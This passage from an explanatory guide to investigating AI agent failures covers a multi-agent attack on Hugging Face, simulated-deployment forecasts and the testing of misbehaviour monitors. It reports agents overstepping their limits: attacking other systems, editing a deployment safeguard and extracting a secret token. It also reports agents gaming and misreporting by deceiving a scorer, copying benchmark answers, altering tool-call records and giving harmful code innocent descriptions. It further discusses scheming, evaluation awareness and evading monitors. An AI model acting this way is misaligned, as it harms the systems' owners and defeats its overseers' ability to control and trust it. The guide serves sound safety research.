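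Re-running some of the sessions from that decision could have tested this. But OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents and barred researchers from using it, according to its July 28 announcement (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues could not query the model, and the analyses they describe all use existing records. Deactivating the model and barring its use were understandable precautions after it had attacked another company, but they also prevented the most direct test of what had caused the attack.

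### Spread and motive

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

In a single session, the first wrong step usually comes from the agent's own reading of its task. In this incident, many agents adopted a plan that others had already made. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Searching either agent's trace alone for the first wrong step would miss part of the cause, so the investigators had to follow messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them.

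To study motive, Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent read the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
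| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. Most agents already had a way to work out their flag. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and submitting the flag would have been enough.

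OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls "a primary driver" of the incident. The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including the mistaken belief about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect the classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate, so their figures of 60 and 30 are rough estimates.

### Missing records and confidence

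Wijk and colleagues are open about what they lacked:

- Some traces end early, and resets of the agents' machines erased parts of others. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.
- Agents also exchanged messages and files elsewhere.
- The investigators saw only one trace from before July 6, although OpenAI had set the start of the period at June 26. Fortune gives the period as July 7 to 13, which is closer to what they could study.
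- In at least 96 traces, about 7%, an agent had interfered with the record of a tool call, so that the trace did not match what the machine had run. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests.

Despite the altered tool calls, replaying the prefix would put the model back in the same situation, because the trace still holds the result that the model received. But the files and services might not be in the state the trace implies, so an investigator would need a separate record from outside the agent's machine to find out what happened.

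The analysis agents were another source of doubt. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents on the board, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident that they would have caught any.

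They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of the wording, but they stand by their conclusions. Their counts of agents and messages, which they could check against the records, deserve more confidence than their account of motives, and they call their answers preliminary. METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

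### Choose what to read among thousands of sessions

Searching for known signs is the obvious way to start, but it can easily miss behaviour that nobody thought to describe. OpenAI's first selection shows how much such a search can leave out. Wijk and colleagues had also searched for deception on an earlier visit, but they found the altered tool calls only on the third, with more traces and further analysis.

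Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool for finding behaviour that nobody has described yet. It compares groups of sessions, such as different models on the same tasks, and directs a human reviewer to whatever one group does unusually often:

1. It divides each session into single tool calls.
2. A language model summarises each call without details of the particular project, so that two agents searching different programs for a function get similar summaries.
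3. A second model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and Hodoscope arranges them on a flat map with similar actions close together.
4. For each point *p* on the map, Hodoscope compares how densely each group's actions cluster there.
5. The reviewer opens a few actions from the places where one group stands out and decides whether they are a problem.

With *K* groups, the comparison in stage 4 is:

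$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

Here *f̂*_g(*p*) is the density of group *g*'s actions at that point. If 2% of one model's actions are lookups of old versions of a program, and almost none of the other models' actions are, the difference is clearly positive in the part of the map where those lookups fall, even though the behaviour is rare. Hodoscope can also suggest an order for reading the actions, favouring distinctive places on the map and avoiding actions close to those it has already suggested.

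Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on three sets of coding sessions in which agents had cheated. Researchers already knew about the cheating in two of them. In the third, Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's developers removed. Using Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues found that some agents had copied the code from the project's history, which nobody had reported before. After the maintainers fixed the problem, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

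| Sessions | Actions read before the first confirmed case, with Hodoscope | In random order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 | 6-fold |
| SWE-bench, with the model iQuest | 3 | 29 | About 10-fold |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 | About 23-fold |

These are averages over ten runs, and they cover only the work needed to find one example. Finding every affected session takes a further search, though by then the reviewer knows what to search for. The test also began with the group in which the cheating had occurred, whereas a real reviewer might have to look through several groups first. A version that didn't compare groups did almost as well on Commit0 and SWE-bench, with averages of one and four actions. Only the result on ImpossibleBench, where that version needed 62 actions, gives much support for comparing groups.

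The choice of groups matters because a comparison can't reveal bad behavior that every group shows to the same extent. Comparing agents on the Hugging Face message board with each other might have hidden the attack, because nearly all of them joined it. Agents with solvable tasks, or the same model in another evaluation, would have made a better comparison. Hodoscope also analyzes one action at a time, so it could miss a problem that spans several actions, such as the three $80 refunds.

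A team should therefore add a random sample of sessions to those it selects by searching or comparing. If 100 random sessions contain no breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the sample contains a breach that the searches missed, that would show the searches are incomplete.

### Stated reasoning as evidence of intention

An agent's written reasoning can reveal an intention before its actions do, as it did with the Hugging Face credentials. The reasoning in that incident was often frank. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and a search for attempts to disguise the reasoning found none. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. An investigator should expect less frankness if the developer does train on it.

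Even when an agent's reasoning is frank, the step where it first states an intention is only the latest point at which the intention could have formed. The disk-cleaning agent first writes at step 4 that it will delete the backups, but its plan at step 2 may already have been leading toward that. Mentioning an action also doesn't show that the agent intends it, since agents often list options they never take. An investigator should therefore mark separately where the agent mentions an action, where it decides on it and where it begins.

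If an agent never states an intent to conceal its actions, that proves little about whether it concealed them. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. But agents gave harmful changes innocent descriptions, and the agent that submitted code to Hugging Face called it "isolated diagnostics". Here, the agents' actions are better evidence of concealment than their reasoning.

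A stated reason can also be sincere for practical purposes but mistaken, like the agents' belief about the scorer. It may also not be what drove the action. If the model is still available, the team can test this by removing the stated reason from the prefix and re-running from there. A clear drop in breaches would suggest that the reason mattered. An unchanged rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may write the same reason again.

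The incident report should say that the agent "first stated the intention at step 4", quote the agent's wording, and describe what it did next. The report should not say that the agent formed the intention at step 4, because a trace can't show when that happened.

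## Simulate a deployment with recorded sessions and simulated tools

Recordings used to diagnose past failures can also help predict future ones. Suppose the company wants to give its support agent a newer model and needs to know how often the new version would pay refunds it shouldn't. It can take thousands of recorded conversations, cut each one off at a customer's message, and let the new model answer in place of the old one. The share of bad answers is a forecast of the rate in real use.

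OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation and published it in June 2026 with a test on its own chat models. The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a kind of misbehaviour would become much more or much less common. But its forecasts of the actual rates were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same.

### The procedure

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps for a deployed model *Y* and a candidate model *X*:

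1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard *Y*'s answer and everything after it.
2. Have *X* write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, write a grading prompt for each kind and freeze the prompts. The share of responses that a grader flags is the forecast.
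5. After the release, run the same graders on *X*'s real conversations and compare the rates.

If *r*(*X* → *Y*) is the rate of some behaviour when *X* answers prefixes from *Y*, and *r*(*X*) is its rate when people really use *X*, the method assumes:

$$r(X \to Y) \approx r(X)$$

The graders have to stay frozen because a team that changed one after the release could, even unintentionally, bring the rate measured in real conversations closer to its forecast. But a frozen grader can be inaccurate. If it misses half of all cases in both the simulated and the real conversations, the forecast will still look right.

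### The test on ChatGPT conversations

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everything from Codex, so the results mainly concern ordinary chat.

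GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

The simulation was compared with two alternatives. The first was Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult prompts from real use that covers only nine of the harmful-content categories. OpenAI already reports results on this set in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The second was the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

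### Predicting the direction of a change

In 13 cases covered by Challenging Prompts, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

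Part of the gap comes from extremist content, where Challenging Prompts produced no failures for any of the models. It therefore could not predict a change, and it missed three of the 13 cases. That is a real weakness in the prompts, but without those cases the scores are nine and seven out of ten. Also, nine of the 13 cases come from retrospective tests on models that OpenAI had already released.

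For smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in nine. Developers can't know before a release which changes will be large, so they have to go by the size of the forecast change. Judging from the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues publish, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those, so a large forecast change is worth taking seriously.

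### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the models. For a behaviour that really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, that error would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation comes from some behaviours always being far more common than others, so last year's rates would probably correlate strongly with the real rates too.

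The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, the only model whose real rates nobody on the team had looked at beforehand. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
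| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact something its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. The simulation predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which no forecast based on GPT-5.2's rates could have done. The method did worst on calculator hacking, in the last row, where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that a known problem had almost disappeared when it had become three times as common.

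Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test found no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). The result depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have had the better average without its poor forecast for false statements of fact, but it would have been much further behind without its success on tool results.

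The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This is partly inevitable, because assuming no change is more accurate the less a rate changes, while the simulation has some error even when the behaviour stays the same.

Against Challenging Prompts, the simulation's forecasts were better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). That result is weaker than it looks. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team saw the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either rival (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13).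 The team discloses all of this and warns against treating the final comparison with Challenging Prompts as confirmation.

### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate the two errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on prefixes from its own conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

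$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the prefix error, which compares conversations from different sources using the same model and simulator. The second is the environment error, which compares simulation with real use, keeping the model and the source of the conversations the same. If the simulated environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by accident.

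The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the responses with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. If they are right, better engineering could remove many of the worst errors, but they have not yet shown this with a new set of chat forecasts.

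The prefix error can be measured only after a release, but a team can check the environment beforehand by simulating the old model on its own conversations. For example, the simulated GPT-5.2 produced harassment 37.6 times per 100,000 responses, while the real one did so 56.0 times. This gap was a reason to expect that the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 would also be too low, and it was (36.5, against a real rate of 63.4). Scaling the forecast up by the same ratio would have given 54, but the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse. A team should therefore use the check to decide which forecasts to trust and be careful about adjusting the numbers.

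This also helps explain why the simulation was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common between models than at predicting its rate. If the environment distorts both models' behaviour in the same way, the distortion largely cancels out when the team compares them.

Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations to reduce the prefix error. Within a single model's deployment, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in what users asked explain only part of the variation.

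### New misbehaviour and rare misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT during the period. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1 retrospectively, their automated audit found it, although they started from conversations with GPT-5, which did not have the problem. So a simulation can reveal a fault that is absent from the recordings it starts from. The result covers a single, fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of what the audit can detect.

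For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the team's prediction that none would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations, and calculator hacking is the only known example that could have tested that assumption.

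Rare behaviour is harder to find. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 responses has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 600,000 responses. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would appear in fewer than one in ten simulations of a million conversations each.

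One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. If risky conversations make up 1% of real use and half of the sample, each failure among them counts as a fiftieth. This doesn't help with failures that depend on an ability the old model lacked, since few old conversations would call for it. Williams and colleagues say developers still need tests designed to provoke those failures.

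### Can the model tell that it is a simulation?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and the forecast would then be too low. Williams and colleagues looked for this in three ways, using GPT-5.2 both to write the responses and to detect signs of awareness:

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model labels the conversation as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
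| The reasoning says that this is a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor the answer | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

(The conventional tests in the second row are only the two groups designed to test alignment.)

The model could often recognize conventional tests by their form, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. In most of the 5% of real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

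In this comparison, GPT-5.2 answered prefixes from its own conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate continues a conversation that another model began, and may detect that the earlier answers don't sound like its own. The detector also had to choose between real use and an evaluation, which is an easier test for the simulation to pass than a side-by-side comparison with the real response.

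### A tool simulator for coding agents

A coding agent is much harder to simulate than a chat because a team can rarely restore all the files and services the agent depends on. Letting an unreleased model use the live versions instead could cause the damage the team is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, choosing only from sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. They then had GPT-5.5 write the last turn again. A turn here is everything the agent does after one user message, and it can include a large number of tool calls. GPT-5.4 supplied the results, with four aids:

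- The original session. If GPT-5.5 makes the same call as GPT-5.4 did, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt that result for a similar call. It can also repeat outages from the original session, which is useful because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.
- The repository as it was at the time, including files that nobody had yet committed. The simulator can run a command there, as long as the command needs no network access, and return the actual output.
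- A database of tool calls and results from other sessions, which shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would have returned.

This combines the sources of tool results available in an ordinary replay, and the simulator has to invent only what the others can't provide.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 judge the same prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean it was guessing. Each aid they tested raised the figure by itself, and the gains seemed to add up. The aids probably matter in different situations. The original session is less useful once the new model takes a different path, which is when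 a working copy of the repository is most useful.

The 49.5% comes from a single judge, GPT-5.4, which was also the model used as the simulator. Williams and colleagues spent eight rounds tuning the simulator and judge prompts against each other. A stronger judge might find differences that GPT-5.4 missed. On the other hand, the two endings also came from different models, so the judge could have used differences in style, as well as the simulator's mistakes, to tell them apart.

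A more direct check is to compare the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour with the real ones. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the simulated rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real rates. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. The coding-agent results therefore show that the method can reproduce known rates, but do not yet show that it can predict new ones.

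### Later use in system cards

OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it had the model answer prefixes from recent GPT-5.4 conversations, and it warns in the system card that such results drift as people's use changes. The GPT-5.6 system card has separate forecasts for ChatGPT and for use inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of a later simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the last turn of each. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

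| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at grade 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at grade 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning shows awareness of being evaluated | 2.8% | 9.6% |

In one flagged session, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried to deploy the changes. In another, a user wanted help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In both sessions, Astra was pursuing the user's goal.

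Astra had 53% fewer flags at grade 3 or above. Because the counts are small, the real reduction could be from about 30% to 70%, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. There are two other reasons for caution.

The first is that the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Part of the reduction could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. The examples above would be visible from the actions alone, but a false claim about completed work might not be.

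The other reason is evaluation awareness. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original ones. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at grade 3. This is evidence against awareness as the main explanation, although a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The original sessions came from several models, so part of the difference between 9.6% and 0.76% may reflect Astra's habits rather than flaws in the simulation. In the side-by-side test, a GPT-5.6 Sol judge mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, which is further from the 50% expected from guessing than the earlier 49.5%.

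The card also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that used simulated tools but invented situations. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs whose instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into someone else's open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out the simulator's mistakes.

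The institute doesn't yet know whether these suspicions affected what Astra did. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their limits, so a suspicion in the trace is not enough reason to discard a run.

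### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors can't sample private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

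Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations as prefixes and got an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be enough to detect a large difference between models, but not a small one.

The averages hide a serious weakness with agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The WildChat conversations offer few chances for such failures, because about two thirds contain no more than two user messages and 3% consist only of a greeting.

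Outsiders also lack the models' full reasoning. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category. Errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as expected when the grader can't check the model's answer against doubts expressed in its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. Ordinary chats may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. They admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing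 GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out favouritism because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

No one seems to have independently replicated the forecasts so far. An outside group could repeat the WildChat simulation, but only the developer can compare the resulting predictions with real rates. Another AI company could repeat the whole study with its own conversations, which would also show whether the method works for models other than OpenAI's. OpenAI's own published checks against later use stop at GPT-5.4, which the company has since replaced several times.

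### Simulating a company's own agent

A company changing the model behind its support agent would have far fewer recordings than OpenAI. If it simulates 10,000 conversations and finds no wrongful refunds, the true rate could still be about three in 10,000. Conversations with hidden instructions may be so rare that the sample contains none. The company should add simulations of known attacks and report those results separately, because including them in the overall rate would make wrongful refunds look far more common than they are.

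It should first check the environment by running the old model on the same prefixes. If the simulated and real rates of wrongful refunds are similar, it can compare the two models directly, as OpenAI did with Astra.

For an agent, it also matters where the prefix ends. If the prefix in the disk session ends with the user's request, the new model makes its own plan, and replaying many sessions this way shows how often it makes mistakes. If the prefix ends after step 2, the new model starts with the old model's plan to delete the largest folders, backups included, which tests whether it would recover from another model's mistake. Only the first method forecasts the new agent's behaviour, so the company should cut at user messages, as OpenAI does, and let the agent finish its turn. In a conversation with several user messages, the earlier answers will still be the old model's. OpenAI found no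 meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but its preliminary experiments may not apply to an agent whose early actions change what it can do later.

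## Test a monitor on replayed and simulated agents before relying on it

A simulation can forecast how often a new agent will misbehave, but some of that misbehaviour will still reach real customers. If the company buys a monitor to catch it, the company should find out before relying on the monitor how many bad sessions it misses, how often it flags good ones, and whether its alarms come early enough to prevent damage. Measuring this requires sessions already known to be good or bad.

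### Sources of test behaviour

Real misbehaviour is rare, so testers usually have to produce most of it themselves.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incident, which the monitor reads | Whether the monitor would have flagged a failure that really happened | There are few incidents, and they come from earlier agents |
| Incident environment, which the agent runs in again | What the agent does after the monitor steps in | The agent may not misbehave this time |
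| Normal session with a planted error | Whether the monitor finds one bad step among realistic ones | The planted step may look out of place |
| Wholly synthetic trace | How the monitor handles failures that nobody has recorded yet | A model wrote it, and real misbehaviour may look different |
| Model instructed to misbehave in a sandbox | How the monitor handles real tool calls with real results | The model is following an order, which a deployed agent would not be |

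For the support agent, the recorded refund fraud belongs in the first row. A tester could plant an error by taking an ordinary conversation about a late parcel and inserting a refund the customer never asked for.

None of these sources gives a realistic false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate requires ordinary sessions from real use. Nobody will have checked all of them, so someone should read each alarm before counting it as false.

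### OpenAI's replay of past incidents

After its long-running model got around several restrictions, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. To test the monitor, the company replayed "a small set" of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access to the model and reports no serious circumvention over the following several weeks.

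This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many environments it replayed, the detection rate, or the false-alarm rate. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has since been tuning it to interrupt users less, so false alarms were probably common. The test may also have been too easy. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the developers probably knew the test cases while designing the monitor.

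The low-severity rating depends on how severity is defined. In one of the misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out and did no harm. A team that grades attempts as well as damage might have rated this miss as serious, so teams should write down their severity scale before they see the results.

OpenAI also notes that a rerun may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and the rebuilt environment is imperfect. If the agent behaves well this time and the monitor raises no alert, the result is neither a miss nor a catch, because there was nothing to detect. It doesn't show whether the monitor would have detected the original misbehaviour.

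Suppose the company reruns the refund session 20 times, and the agent pays the refund in eight of them. The monitor raises an alarm in six of those eight and stays silent in the other 12 reruns. Its detection rate is six out of eight, or 75%. The other 12 reruns belong in a separate count of good sessions without a false alarm. Including them in the detection rate would give 30% if they counted as misses, or 90% if they counted as successes.

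A monitor that pauses sessions complicates this count. If it stops the support agent during the order lookup, nobody can tell whether the agent would have gone on to pay the refund. The team should therefore first run the monitor in a mode that only records alarms and lets the session continue.

### Anthropic's monitors on the original traces

Running a monitor on the original trace guarantees that its input includes the misbehaviour. Anthropic tested several monitors this way in September 2026. The traces came from three incidents in which its Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises that someone had accidentally left connected to the internet.

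One of the monitors was auto mode, a classifier in the coding agent Claude Code that checks tool calls before they run. Another was an offline monitor, which reads traces afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Actions that the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% |
| Internal research model | 7% | Enough to flag the incident (no rate given) |

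The offline monitor did worst on the incident that worried Anthropic most. The monitor relied on Mythos 5's incorrect written account of the situation. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%. In the research model's incident, the reasoning helped the monitor, which flagged the incident only after the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing. A team should test its monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning.

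An old trace can't show what the agent would have done after a block, so Anthropic also re-ran a few sessions from the blocked action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, and auto mode blocked it again. Anthropic calls these experiments limited, but they show why the share of blocked actions is a poor measure of safety. Blocking half the actions may be enough if the agent gives up after a block, but too little if it keeps trying.

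### Planted errors need a clean twin

In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some of the attacks that auto mode missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

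The held-back attacks make it possible to tell whether the classifier had improved in general or had only learned to recognise the examples.

A planted error can also fail to test the monitor at all. For *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) generated 120 bundles of accounting documents for fictional manufacturing companies. Each bundle held ten related files, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. They planted one error in each of 100 bundles, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence, at one of four levels of difficulty.

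An early-stage audit agent processed each of these 100 bundles twice, once with the error and once without it. Another 20 bundles had only a clean version, which brought the total to 220 runs. The monitors tracked the agent's work, such as how completely it extracted data and how long each stage took, but didn't check the accounts themselves. Their alarms were the same whether or not the documents contained an error.

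Boston and colleagues trace this to two faults in the agent. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared related documents never received them. The agent therefore reported no errors whatever the documents contained, so the planted errors did not change its behaviour and a monitor of that behaviour had nothing to detect.

Two of the monitors raised an alarm in every run. One had found a real fault, the use of the invoice template for all documents. The other flagged half the documents as missing, because the simulator had counted hidden system files and gave the total as 20 instead of 10. That mistake in the test produced 220 of the 243 findings that the method passed to human investigators.

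If the test had used only the 100 error runs, both monitors would have appeared to detect every error. But they raised just as many alarms on the clean runs, where there was no error. A team should check that its agent handles clean sessions properly before planting errors, and then check that the planted error changes what the agent does.

### Monitors developed on synthetic traces

A company that has had no incidents can still develop a monitor on synthetic traces. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a monitor detects scheming in more realistic sessions. An agent is scheming when it pursues a goal that conflicts with its task and deceives people about it.

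Two programs, STRIDE and Gloom, each generated 1,000 traces. In STRIDE, one model writes a whole session, including the tool results, and another rates how realistic it looks. If the rating is below seven out of ten, the first model rewrites it. In Gloom, one model plays the agent and another invents the tool results. Half of the traces show scheming, and half show an honest agent.

Both programs needed safeguards against spoiling their own data. STRIDE's realism rater at first flagged the scheming itself as unrealistic, so the rewriting step removed it until Storf and colleagues instructed the rater to ignore the scheming. Checking the labels could also skew the data, because a model that discards every trace in which it can't find the scheming removes the hardest cases and makes a similar monitor look better than it is. The researchers therefore told the checking model the hidden goal,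 so that it only had to confirm that the agent carried it out.

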